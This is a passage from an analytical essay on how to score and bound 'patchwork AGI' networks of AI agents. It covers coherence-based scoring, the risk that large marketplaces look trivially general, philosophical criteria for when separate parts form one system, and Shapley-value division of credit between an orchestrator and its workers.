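A pass mark in each domain yields a profile. Many readers want one number, and Hendrycks and colleagues get theirs by averaging ten abilities, which lets a strength in one make up for a hole in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory should not look half general because it is good at mathematics. The proposed replacement starts from the generalised mean of the domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

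AGI(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The assessor chooses *p*, which is unrelated to the probabilities above. The formula gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. As *p* falls, weak domains lower the result more. The final score averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, with a tiny floor in place of zero scores so that the formula still works. GPT-5's score falls from 58% by Fourati's plain average to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

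Fourati applies the measure only to single models, but it can also be applied to the invented collective. One specialist alone has a plain average of 42% over the ten domains and a coherence score of about 38%. The collective at *q* = 0.9 scores 84% in every domain, so its plain average and coherence score are both 84%. If it lost all ability in one domain and kept 84% in the other nine, its plain average would fall to about 76%, but its coherence score would fall to about 31%.

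Filling that gap would raise the average by 8 points and the coherence score by 53. A developer may need years of research to give a single model a missing ability, whereas a collective may only need to recruit a member that has it. The coherence score is therefore strict for a collective with a gap and very generous for one that has just recruited to fill it. If an assessor calculates it from the envelope instead of the achieved score, the collective gets the full increase just by listing the new member.

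A single score for a broad domain can also hide gaps within it. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning with an ordinary average of the subtests, but 19% with a weighted geometric mean, because it got zero for adapting to changed rules. A collective's score for "law" could similarly hide the fact that no member knows Brazilian tax law.

In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) does not let a strong domain compensate for a weak one. An agent's score for a family of tasks is its worst result on any test battery in that family, and the agent reaches a level only if its score for every family clears that family's threshold. Under this rule, the collective with a gap in one domain fails until it fills that gap, however well it does in the other nine. This seems closer to what most people mean by "general", though a single badly designed battery could make an otherwise capable system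 fail.

### Why a large marketplace always looks general

Adding even a poor member to a collective can never lower its envelope, which is the best score any member gets in each domain. Once a marketplace contains one good seller for each domain, its envelope passes in every domain, even if no buyer could find those sellers. A telephone directory of human specialists would pass too. The trivialisation problem is that a large enough collective always looks general by its envelope, so we learn almost nothing about it from that result.

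Scoring question by question is worse, because the collective gets credit for any member's lucky guess. If twenty programs guess at random among four options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7% of questions. Taking the best member's score in each domain prevents this inflation, since each guesser would score about 25% over many questions.

Zhang and Yao measured both scores for every subset of their seven models. The share of questions that at least one model got right kept rising as the pool grew, while routed accuracy typically peaked at three or four models. Additional models gave some right answers, but they also consistently repeated wrong ones, which made the right ones harder to pick out. The loss from a larger pool was small, however. When Zhang and Yao chose a subset on some questions and tested it on others, its advantage over the full pool held on school mathematics but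 disappeared on graduate-level science. The results are stronger evidence that extra models soon stop helping than that they do harm.

Several changes to the test could restore some meaning to the result. The most important is for the assessor to send every task to the same address, as an ordinary customer would, without hinting at which member should handle it. The collective then has to find its own specialist, and the assessor records the achieved score. For B's service, the address is B's orchestrator. An open network has no official entry point, so an assessor would have to try several and report the range of scores.

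Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, tried something like this on MoltBook, a social platform with over two million AI agents. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, posted tasks that ranged from very hard academic questions to simple counting games. The society did far worse on the hard questions than frontier models working alone. Most posts received no reply, although agents that did join in could often combine information correctly. The best-member envelope, meaning the best score any member could reach on each task, may well have been high, but someone who posted a question could get little of that ability. Because MoltBook's agents didn't have to answer, a paid marketplace would probably do better.

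A fixed budget stops a collective from succeeding simply by making many attempts. Chojecki's scores all assume a stated limit on resources such as calls, computing time or human interventions. If the budget covers one answer per task, the twenty guessers' success rate falls back to 25%. For a marketplace, the limit should also cover searching for sellers and checking their work. A budget does not restrict membership, though. A network of a million agents can stay within it by calling only one, provided its router can select the right one.

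Using new tasks and keeping them secret until the test prevents an organiser from recruiting a specialist for each question. It also exposes routing tables that fit only the questions used to build them. This works only if the membership is fixed, since an open network could otherwise recruit after seeing the tasks. Freezing the membership also ensures that tests on different days measure the same collective. But it stops an open network from finding new members when no current member is suitable, an ability that distinguishes it from other collectives. One compromise is to freeze the router and the rules for admitting members but allow recruitment within the budget.

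The remaining option is to compare the collective with a human team or firm, giving each side the same budget and a single point of request. This removes the advantage that comes merely from having many members. A firm of ten professionals can do many things that none of them could do alone, and nobody takes this as evidence of a superhuman mind. The Levels of AGI grid already does this in part, since its human baseline combines different specialists. However, somebody must choose the size of the firm, and a network that beats a firm of five may lose to one of five hundred. Matching the two sides by cost is less arbitrary than matching them by headcount, since an agent can split itself into many copies. The comparison also answers a different question from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose standard is a single adult.

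The single point of request is the only one of these remedies that replaces the envelope with the achieved score. The budget, the secret tasks and the stable membership keep that score from being inflated, and the comparison with a human firm helps an assessor interpret it.

### Two readings of the recognition test

Tomašev and colleagues offer a test designed for networks. They suggest that a patchwork AGI has emerged when a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. The phrase "tasks that no member can solve alone" is ambiguous.

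On a whole-range reading, no member can do everything that the network does. On a task-by-task reading, each task that counts must itself be beyond every member. If *S*(*m*) is the set of tasks that member *m* can solve and *S*(network) is the set that the network can solve, the conditions are:

- **Whole-range:** *S*(network) covers enough domains, and no single *S*(*m*) does.
- **Task-by-task:** the part of *S*(network) that lies outside every *S*(*m*) covers enough domains.

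The two tests give opposite results for a collective that only forwards whole tasks. The five specialists with a good router pass the whole-range test because together they cover ten domains, while each covers only two. They fail the task-by-task test completely because each task the collective solves is one that some specialist could have solved alone.

The paper by Tomašev and colleagues supports both readings. They describe patchwork AGI partly as routing each task to the most skilled agent, which fits the whole-range reading. But they also propose monitoring for new collaborations that produce qualitatively new capabilities, which merely forwarding tasks does not do. They also suggest looking for "intelligence cores", stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information.

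The specialists can pass the stricter test if the router splits tasks into steps. On a task whose two steps belong to different specialists, either specialist alone succeeds 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time, while the collective at *q* = 0.9 succeeds 0.84² ≈ 71% of the time, just above the 70% pass mark. With three steps for three specialists, the figures are about 8% and 59%, so the collective succeeds about seven times as often as any member but still fails the test. The result therefore depends heavily on the success rate an assessor requires before saying that a network "routinely" solves a task.

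The task-by-task reading has the odd consequence that a network whose members all improve could lose its status while getting better at everything. If company A releases a model that can write the whole financial report alone, the report no longer counts in the network's favour, although the network can still produce it. That would be reasonable if A's model had become general, because the network would no longer be a patchwork, but a model can learn to write financial reports without becoming general.

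"Alone" also needs a definition. In one exercise that Pappu and colleagues borrowed from psychology, a team ranks candidates for student president. In one version, each member holds private information about a different candidate, and the team can find the best one only by pooling this information. No member can do this from its own notes, but perhaps any of them could if given all the notes. Similarly, B could make its network look more general by withholding the company's filings from everyone except C. An assessor should therefore give each member all the materials before concluding that it can't do a task alone. Some tasks would still be too much for any single member, such as those with more text than one agent can take in at once.

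Each reading suits a different purpose. A customer who wants to know whether a network could replace a versatile employee needs the whole-range test, and does not care how many members do the work. The task-by-task test matters more for safety monitoring. If a network only forwards tasks, testing its members separately can reveal everything it can do, provided someone combines the results. Those separate tests would miss tasks that need several members at once.

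## When do separate parts count as one system?

Scoring a collective presupposes that its members form one system, unlike the people listed in a telephone directory. Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several criteria for distinguishing a system from a mere list. Most of them had brains, tools, firms or courts in mind, so applying their criteria to B's financial report takes some interpretation.

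### Stronger links inside than outside

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, looked at how strongly parts affect one another. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes an imaginary building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

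Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is large between neighbours in one room and small between cubicles separated by a room wall. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts can be sorted into groups so that every *r*ᵢⱼ between groups is below some small number ε. Each group behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature over long periods.

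The parts of B's service interact through messages instead of heat. The distance between the firms doesn't matter, because Simon identifies social groups by who interacts with whom and notes that telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances. Suppose B's scaffold calls A's model two hundred times while producing the report, but contacts C, D and the checker only once or twice each. An assessor who requires at least ten exchanges for a strong link would count only the model and scaffold as one system, while an assessor who requires just one would also include C, D and the checker.

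Simon accepts that the result depends on the cut-off, ε. In chemistry, an ε just below the strength of a covalent bond picks out single molecules, and a lower one would pick out clusters of molecules. Similarly, B's orchestrator could be a system within a larger system, B's whole team.

A weak link can still matter a great deal. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) names non-linear causation, where a small cause can have a large effect, as a problem for near-decomposability. C sends only one table, but a lost minus sign in it could reverse the report's conclusion. An assessor could measure influence instead of traffic, by checking how much the report changes when the table does. C would then belong inside the system, but so would the listed company that wrote the filings, because changing a filing changes the report just as much. Measuring influence therefore identifies what the report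 depends on, but not which of those things produced it.

### Simple connections between components

The philosopher John Haugeland used Simon's ideas to question the line between mind, body and world. His essay *Mind embodied and embedded* brings systems analysis to bear on all three together. Its central definitions, which the philosopher Ken Aizawa quotes in his blog post *Haugeland on Systems*, concern the kind of connection between parts:

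- An interface is a point of contact where the interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple.
- A component is a relatively self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other components only through interfaces.
- A system is a relatively independent composite of components that interact at interfaces.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher explain the idea with a university. The members of a philosophy department argue at length about whom to hire, then send the dean a short report. The argument is a high-bandwidth interaction within one component, even if the members' offices are scattered across campus. The report is a low-bandwidth interaction between components.

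Haugeland gives the example of driving from Berkeley to San Jose. He picks the right road, stays on it and gets off at the end. The road guides him continuously, as a memorised route otherwise would, so he counts the driver and the road as one intelligent system.

In B's service, the most intricate connections are inside A's model, where huge arrays of numbers pass between layers at every step. C returns a table and D returns a set of ratios, and these outputs are simple enough to mark both as separate components. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol make these connections even simpler and more reliable. By Haugeland's criterion, the protocols that allow a patchwork to form therefore also keep its parts distinct. Separate components can still form a larger system, but only if the whole is relatively independent of its surroundings. B's team only partly meets that condition, since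 C and D may also work for B's competitors.

Aizawa objected that some systems have no such connections. Anatomists speak of the muscular system, although the muscles of the eye do not interact with those of the calf. A common function and mechanism seem to unite them. A reader replied that two mobile phones share both and are still not a system, and another suggested that the muscles, bones and tendons of one arm make a better example. Aizawa conceded that a common function is not enough, and thought that science probably uses several concepts of system. A marketplace category such as "translation agents" resembles the muscles, because its members do the same kind of work without working together.

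Components can also be separate despite high bandwidth between them. Two data centres may exchange enormous files through a standard connection, yet an engineer could replace either without changing the other. Ease of replacement may be a better sign of a boundary between components. By that measure, C and D are separate from the orchestrator, but A's model is also separate from B's scaffold if B could switch to a competitor's model over a weekend.

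### The notebook and the pencil

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking were it done inside the head. They cite measurements of people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players rotate shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit, which they would otherwise have to do by imagining the rotation.

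Their best-known case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Four features of the case support this:

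- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure that the fourth condition is necessary, because people might acquire beliefs without ever noticing them. They do not require a fast connection. In their example, Lucy's biological memory has only a poor link to the rest of her brain, but she still has beliefs as long as she can retrieve the information when she needs it. Their notebook argument therefore allows slower connections than Haugeland's bandwidth criterion does.

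The notes that B's orchestrator writes for itself and rereads meet all four conditions. C's parser meets the first three if the orchestrator always uses it for filings and accepts its tables. The human checker is a harder case. Clark and Chalmers allow one person's beliefs to be held by another, such as a trusted accountant or a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals. But B hires its checker through a marketplace, perhaps a different person each time, and pays for criticism of the draft. The open network fits the conditions least well. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of them for most users, and an orchestrator has even less reason to trust an unknown seller automatically.

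The trust condition has an odd consequence for AI systems. If B starts checking C's tables against the original filings, B's orchestrator no longer endorses the tables automatically, and C becomes less clearly part of the system. A careful firm would then count as running a smaller system than a careless firm with the same suppliers. Trust makes sense as a condition for belief, because people act on their beliefs without checking them each time, but it suits capability less well, since checking usually makes a team better at its work.

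Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole argument rests on a mistaken inference from "X is coupled to Y" to "X is part of Y", which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The neurons that drive a muscle, for example, are coupled to it but are not part of it. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they mock the inference by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they make the same point with a gardener and lopping shears. Somebody may treat the two as one system, but the processes that contract the gardener's muscles do not continue into the blades.

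They therefore ask what makes a process cognitive. They argue that one necessary condition is non-derived content, which is meaning that does not depend on people agreeing on it. Thoughts have such content, but written words, including those in Otto's notebook, do not.

Adams and Maher reply that Haugeland claimed that driver and road together make up a third thing, not that the road becomes part of the driver. They add that the pencil is a poor example because the mathematician works out 2 + 2 before writing down the answer. In long multiplication, by contrast, the position of the written digits helps produce the result. The blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) quotes a different reply from Clark, who finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether one part, whether a neuron or a pencil, is "cognitive" by itself. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*,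 he attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding.

Aizawa is not persuaded that coupling two things tightly creates a third, since chewing gum stuck to a shoe does not. But according to his post *Haugeland's Argument* (2012), he and Adams accept that a cognitive system may extend beyond the body, as long as nobody concludes that the cognitive process does too. A computing system likewise has parts that do not compute, such as a fan. On that view, B's team could be one system even if only some of its parts think.

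Non-derived content is hard to use as a test for AI. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's internal states have meaning of their own or only derive it from human text. If they derive it, even the bare model fails, and the test cannot help an assessor choose among wider boundaries. If the meaning is their own, A's model passes, and so does any model inside D's agent, but the table that travels between them still fails. Adams and Aizawa also argued that brains process information in a special way, citing the inability of electronic devices to handle language or recognise faces. AI now does both, so that evidence no longer supports their view, though AI's processes may still differ from the brain's.

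Adams and Maher agree that coupling alone doesn't make separate parts one system. A bungee jumper and the cord are tightly coupled, yet none of the jumper's thinking spreads into the cord. Adams and Maher propose that the whole system must work with meanings and take responsibility for them, which requires a kind of self-criticism. B's team does this to a modest degree when the checker finds an error and the orchestrator corrects the draft, but an open network has nobody to withdraw a bad report.

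### Parts that keep working together

Robert Rupert, another critic of the extended mind, defines a cognitive system in *What Is a Cognitive System?* (2019) as a persisting set of mechanisms that contribute, in overlapping groups, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. He starts from human flexibility, arguing that people can switch between conversation, chess and planning a journey because many lasting mechanisms in the brain work together in changing combinations.

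Rupert uses conditional probabilities to define which mechanisms belong to one system. For each kind of behaviour, the assessor asks how likely one mechanism, or group of mechanisms, is to contribute given that another does. The assessor ranks these probabilities, keeps those above a natural gap, and counts how often each mechanism appears among them. The system consists of the mechanisms whose counts fall above a second gap.

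Suppose B handles five kinds of job and always uses the same parts for a given kind. Every relevant probability is then 1. Each pair of parts has two entries, one for each direction, so a part that works with four others on a job has eight entries.

| Kind of job | A's model | B's scaffold | D's agent | C's parser | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial report | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Data analysis | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
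| Letter | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meeting agenda | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **18** | **12** | **8** | **8** |

The model and scaffold rank highest, and C and the checker look like special-purpose tools. If B takes on twenty more kinds of job that need only the model and scaffold, those two rise to 58 and the gap becomes obvious.

The verdict is less firm than this suggests, because Rupert's full procedure also counts larger groups of parts, and the financial report contains many of them. With all groups included, the original totals become 146 for the model and scaffold, 140 for D, and 130 for C and the checker. The gap nearly disappears because one complicated job now outweighs the other four. Adding the twenty simple jobs raises the model and scaffold to 186 and restores the gap. The result therefore depends on how finely the assessor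 divides work into kinds, and Rupert relies on intuitive categories for this until science supplies better ones.

Clark worried that Rupert's account would break up a mind made of isolated modules, but it requires mechanisms only to contribute to the same behaviour, not to interact. Felipe de Brigard pointed out that brains change with age, so an old record of contributions may mislead. Rupert now considers what each mechanism would contribute in realistic circumstances, as well as what it has contributed. Colin Klein objected that light contributes to everything people do by sight but surely isn't part of them. Rupert replies that light is not a persisting mechanism, because each bit of it acts once and moves on. The same reply would exclude most sellers in an open network, whom B's orchestrator might hire only once.

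Rupert also argues from simplicity. Psychology already has to include a system inside the body that manages notebooks and tools. Once a theory covers that system and its interactions with the tools, calling the combination another system explains nothing new. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Rupert also warns that a loose criterion for what counts as one system could produce many very short-lived systems. An open network that assembles a new team for each job comes close to fitting that description.

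This account gives an especially awkward result for patchwork AGI. In the earlier example of five specialists with perfect routing, the router works with one specialist in each of the ten domains and gets 20 entries, while each specialist gets 4. By Rupert's measure, the router belongs to the system and the specialists are its tools, although they perform all the tasks. A defender of the patchwork hypothesis could answer that Rupert was looking for the analogue of a self, which a collection of services need not have.

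### Three judges and one verdict

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit approach the question from the study of organisations. They treat a group as an agent if it has something like beliefs and aims of its own and can act on them. The discursive dilemma shows why a group's judgements cannot always be those of most of its members.

Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes compensation. By law, the defendant owes it if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

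| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 1 accepts both conditions and finds the defendant liable, while Judges 2 and 3 each reject a different condition and find the defendant not liable. The court therefore holds, by two votes to one on each question, that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. The last finding contradicts the first two taken together.

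The court can restore consistency by voting only on the conditions and deriving the verdict from them. The defendant is then liable, although two of the three judges believe otherwise. If the court votes only on the verdict, the defendant is not liable, but the majority views on the conditions imply the opposite. The problem is not limited to majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, always return a complete and consistent set for the group, give every member equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule using only the members' answers to that question. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes overrule its members on particular points.

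A sceptic can object that the courtroom contains only three people and a rule, so talk of the court's own judgement is just shorthand. List and Pettit agree that a group's judgements depend entirely on what its members think and how it is organised. But they reply that the group's judgement on a question does not depend only on its members' judgements on that same question. Someone who knew only how the judges voted on liability would mispredict a court that derives its verdict from earlier commitments. They would need to follow those commitments, much as they would with a person. A mismatch between group and members is still not enough for agency, because a spreadsheet could combine the three votes in the same way without having any aims.

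B's team could reach such a result. If three agents vote separately on whether a company's revenue is growing, whether its debt is manageable and whether it is therefore sound, their majority answers may conflict. If an orchestrator notices and resolves the conflict, the team has a consistent view, possibly one that most of the agents reject, and so has one ingredient of group agency. The open network lacks this ingredient because two sellers can give B contradictory answers and nothing in the market reconciles them.

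### What would adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses an experiment instead of questions about beliefs to identify agents. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. The paper uses this definition to derive an algorithm that looks for agents in data, because researchers can get their safety analysis wrong if they simply assume where the agents are.

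To apply the idea to B, suppose the bank's software starts to cut off every report after two pages. Once B's orchestrator has this information, it would probably move the main findings to the front. C's parser would keep producing the same tables. Of the two, only the orchestrator passes, although both contribute to the report.

Which parts count as one agent depends on how much time the assessor allows for adaptation and which variables the assessor records. The parser never changes its behaviour while it runs, but C's engineers might retrain it if customers complained. An assessor who counts retraining will find an agent made of the parser and the people who maintain it. If the assessor records only what B's service delivers, the whole team looks like one agent that puts its findings first, whereas recording each part separately shows that most of the adaptation happens in the orchestrator.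 Kenton and colleagues can fairly answer that every experiment requires choosing variables beforehand, and that their choice at least yields a claim that evidence could refute.

Testing an open network requires a carefully designed experiment, because markets adapt to prices all the time. If reports begin to pay better than translations, sellers will move into reports, but this shows only that each seller is an agent. To test the network as a whole, the assessor must change the effect of its joint output without changing what any member earns. For example, investors might start to misread the network's reports and lose money, while buyers pay as before. If the network doesn't change in response, its members are adapting to their own rewards and the network itself is not an agent.

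### The verdicts side by side

For each boundary, the table shows whether the parts inside it count as one system by the criterion on the left.

| Criterion | Bare model | Model with built-in tools | Orchestrator with its agents | That team with its people | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: stronger links inside | Yes | Yes | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off | No |
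| Haugeland: simple interfaces only at the edge | Yes | Several components | Several components | Several components | No |
| Clark and Chalmers: constant, accessible, trusted | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it trusts them unchecked | Unlikely | No |
| Adams and Aizawa: non-derived content throughout | Disputed | No | No | No | No |
| Rupert: shared work on many kinds of task | Yes | Yes, for tools in wide use | Unlikely for C, possible for D | Unlikely | No |
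| List and Pettit: consistent judgements and aims | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possible | Possible | No |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts when effects change | Yes, if told of the change | Yes | Yes, mostly through the orchestrator | Yes, mostly through the orchestrator | Probably not |

The open network, as the running example describes it, fails every test. This does not refute the patchwork hypothesis, which describes a state of affairs that need not involve a single system. But it does make it harder to speak of "an AGI" in the network, as opposed to general capability somewhere in it. The criteria give the most conflicting results for the combination of B's orchestrator and the agents it calls, which is the kind of product that companies now sell.

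### One mind, one agent, one place to send a task

Much of that disagreement arises because the criteria serve different purposes. The notebook debate and Rupert's account concern what it takes to be one mind, with its own memory and thought. List and Pettit, like Kenton and colleagues, ask what it takes to be one agent, which pursues aims and adjusts its actions according to their effects. A customer needs something simpler, which is one thing that accepts a task and returns a result for which it can be credited or blamed.

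A system can have one of these kinds of unity without the others. A cat has one mind and acts for itself, but it can't take on a task such as writing a financial report. A company can take on that task and act as one agent without having a mind. Sakana Fugu accepts a request and returns an answer as if it were one model, although nobody would say that the models in its pool, which come from rival companies, share a mind. On MoltBook, where most posted questions received no reply, the members could take on tasks but the society as a whole hardly could.

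There is a good case that a claim about capability needs only the customer's kind of unity. "This system can write a financial report" means that the system will return a good report if somebody asks for one. Similarly, people don't settle whether a construction firm has beliefs before saying that it can build a bridge. Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities, not processes, supports the same conclusion. It also lets the assessor avoid a dispute about non-derived content that may last for decades. Even Adams and Aizawa allow for a system whose parts do not all think.

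One objection is that a place to send tasks is too easy to create. Anyone could put an enquiry desk in front of a telephone directory and call the result general. But to be general, the desk would have to find the right person, explain the task and return good work within a budget. A desk that did this reliably across a wide range of tasks would be a capable organisation, and the directory would be only a small part of it.

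A more serious objection is that general intelligence includes learning, which seems to require closer integration. Suppose the bank tells B to count leases as debt. A single skilled analyst would remember this in every later calculation. In B's team, the orchestrator might store the instruction while D's agent, which never received it, keeps leaving leases out. But an assessor can detect this failure from outside by giving the team related jobs over several weeks. A team that applies the lesson in every job is integrated enough for the task, and the assessor can give a lower score to one that doesn't without deciding whether it has one mind.

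The harder problem is whether the parts persist. A test score is useful mainly as a prediction, and it predicts little if the parts change before the next request. Rupert's emphasis on lasting mechanisms is therefore useful even to readers with no interest in minds. B can replace C and keep its score meaningful if the new parser does the same work equally well. An open network that assembles different, unrelated components for every job needs at least a stable way of choosing them for its score to remain meaningful.

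People usually want to know more about a system than what it can do. If they fear that it will pursue its own aims or resist correction, they need to know whether it is one agent. If they are concerned that it can suffer, they need to know whether it is one mind. A team of models that passes every task-based test could still be neither, so a high score alone does not justify either worry. It does not remove them either, since any model in the team might have its own aims.

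### Does the boundary depend on the purpose?

Several of these writers leave part of the decision to whoever is asking. Simon lets the analyst choose ε. In *Having Thought*, Haugeland says that which close interactions matter depends on "what we're trying to understand". He gives the example of an ant crossing a beach. If the details of the sand constantly shape the ant's path, someone explaining that path should treat ant and beach as one unit, but a biologist studying the ant's digestion would have no reason to. Clark and Chalmers likewise accept that borderline cases may get different answers in different contexts.

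The same reasoning applies to B. The bank wants to know whether the reports are reliable, so it should assess the whole team, including the checker. Company A wants to know whether its next model needs new safeguards, so testing the model with the tools the company supplies is more useful to it. The two can reach different verdicts without either being wrong, because they asked different questions.

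Rupert, by contrast, expects cognitive systems to be a natural kind, separated by a gap in the data that anyone could find, whatever their purpose. If so, an assessor's purpose determines which systems to study but not where they end. Simon's building partly supports this view. The analyst chooses ε, the amount of heat flow to ignore, but the builder decided where the walls went, and no choice of ε makes one cubicle from each room a sensible group. For B's team, the table of contributions showed no clear gap until B had many more kinds of job. Purpose probably affects the boundaries of young AI services, whose parts change often, more than those of brains.

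If every purpose has its own boundary, a company can also choose whichever one suits it. B could include the checker when it advertises how much its service can do, then leave the checker out when a regulator asks whether the service is powerful enough to need oversight. Assessors can make this harder by stating the purpose and boundary before they see any scores, and by using the same boundary whenever they compare two systems for that purpose.

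## How much of a network's ability belongs to the model that directs it?

With only A's search and code tools, B's orchestrator can already handle three of the five kinds of task in the running example, and C's parser adds a fourth. A sceptic about patchwork AGI can reply that the network deserves little credit for this, because A's model could already do most of the tasks and uses the parser as an accountant uses a calculator. People credit the accountant with the accounts because she decides what to add up, notices when a total looks wrong and could replace the calculator. If this holds for every network directed by a frontier model, most of such a network's generality belongs to the orchestrator, and an assessor who tests that model with its built-in tools misses very little.

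On the opposing view, an orchestrator can assign work to the right agents without having the knowledge to do that work itself. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a system on the principle that a coordinator need not be as capable as the agents it directs. The coordinator has 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and a rough guide to its size), while the smallest worker has 27 billion. The system discards any text the coordinator writes and uses only its choice of which agent should act next. The knowledge in the final answer must therefore come from the workers, and a test of the coordinator alone would miss nearly all of it.

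### Four tests

A solo test gives the orchestrator the whole task, with the same tools but no workers. If B's orchestrator writes reports that are almost as good without C and D, the sceptic has a strong case. An orchestrator swap puts a different model in charge of the same workers, and a worker swap gives the same orchestrator different workers.

Swapping one part for another can mislead because it compares two candidates for a job and does not measure what the job contributes. A football team that exchanges one excellent goalkeeper for another will concede no more goals than before, even though goalkeepers matter. Removing a part altogether avoids this problem, but if the orchestrator and the workers are both indispensable, removing either reduces the score to zero, so each appears to deserve all the credit.

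The fourth test, the Shapley value, deals with this by averaging. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The assessor imagines assembling the system one part at a time, records how much the score rises when each part joins, and averages the results over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is the score of a set of parts *S*, and the system has *n* parts, the credit for part *i* is

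φᵢ = the sum, over every set *S* without *i*, of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

In an invented case, the orchestrator alone scores 40 out of 100, the workers alone score 10, and together they score 90.

| Order of joining | Orchestrator adds | Workers add |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator first | 40 | 50 |
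| Workers first | 80 | 10 |
| **Average** | **60** | **30** |

The orchestrator gets two thirds of the credit, so "mostly its own" is a fair description. If neither side scored anything alone, whichever joined second would add all 90 points, and the shares would be 45 each. "Mostly its own" would then not be justified.

The method can also divide credit for breadth. Suppose that in the running example C's parser can read the bad scans unaided, and D's agent can do the calculations as well as A's model can. A's model then gets full credit for written analysis and news, C gets full credit for the scans, and A's model and D split the calculations. Of the four kinds of task, A's model gets 2.5, C gets 1 and D gets 0.5, which favours the sceptic. Removing parts one at a time would instead make D look worthless, because the service passes all four without it, and would make A's model seem responsible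 for only two.

### What the shares depend on

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total score, parts with identical effects get equal credit, a part that never changes the score gets none, and the credits for two tests add up to the credits for both tests combined. These conditions determine how to divide a given set of scores, but the assessor still has several choices about which scores to collect.

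The orchestrator's share depends partly on how many parts the assessor counts. Suppose the orchestrator, C and D are all indispensable. If the assessor counts C and D as one part, the orchestrator gets half of the 90 points. If the assessor lists them separately, each of the three gets 30, so the orchestrator's share falls to a third although the system is the same. With nine indispensable workers listed separately, its share would be a tenth.

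Interchangeable workers have the opposite effect. Suppose B has two parsers, and the orchestrator needs only one of them to score 90. The orchestrator adds all 90 points unless it joins first, so it gets 60 and each parser gets 15. With seven interchangeable workers, its share would be seven eighths. The accountant's calculator gets little credit partly because any other calculator would have done.

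The result also depends on what replaces a missing part. In the first example, the workers scored 10 without an orchestrator, perhaps because they received no instructions. If a simple program that forwards tasks by keyword replaced the orchestrator, they might score 70. The shares would then be 30 for the orchestrator and 60 for the workers, the reverse of before.

Finally, a directing model's share of the credit for a score can differ from its share of the credit for generality. In the earlier example of five specialists, a router that is right nine times in ten gives the collective an 84% success rate in every domain, while assigning tasks at random would give 42%. The router's share of the success rate is 21 points, or a quarter, and the specialists' share is 63. But the collective passes no domains at the 70% mark with random assignment and ten with the router, so the router and the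 specialists are each credited with five domains, or half of the breadth.

### Shapley credit for teams of language models

Researchers have recently begun to use Shapley values to train teams of models, because a team learns faster if each member's reward reflects its own contribution. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) set out the theory in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* for a team of a planner, a database agent and an analyst. A member that lowers the team's score gets negative credit. To estimate what would happen without one member, they propose replaying the recorded conversation up to that member's first turn, then letting the others continue while the missing member does nothing or a fixed reference model fills in. This suits an analyst that joins late, but an orchestrator usually acts first, so there is almost nothing to replay and its credit depends heavily on what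 replaces it.

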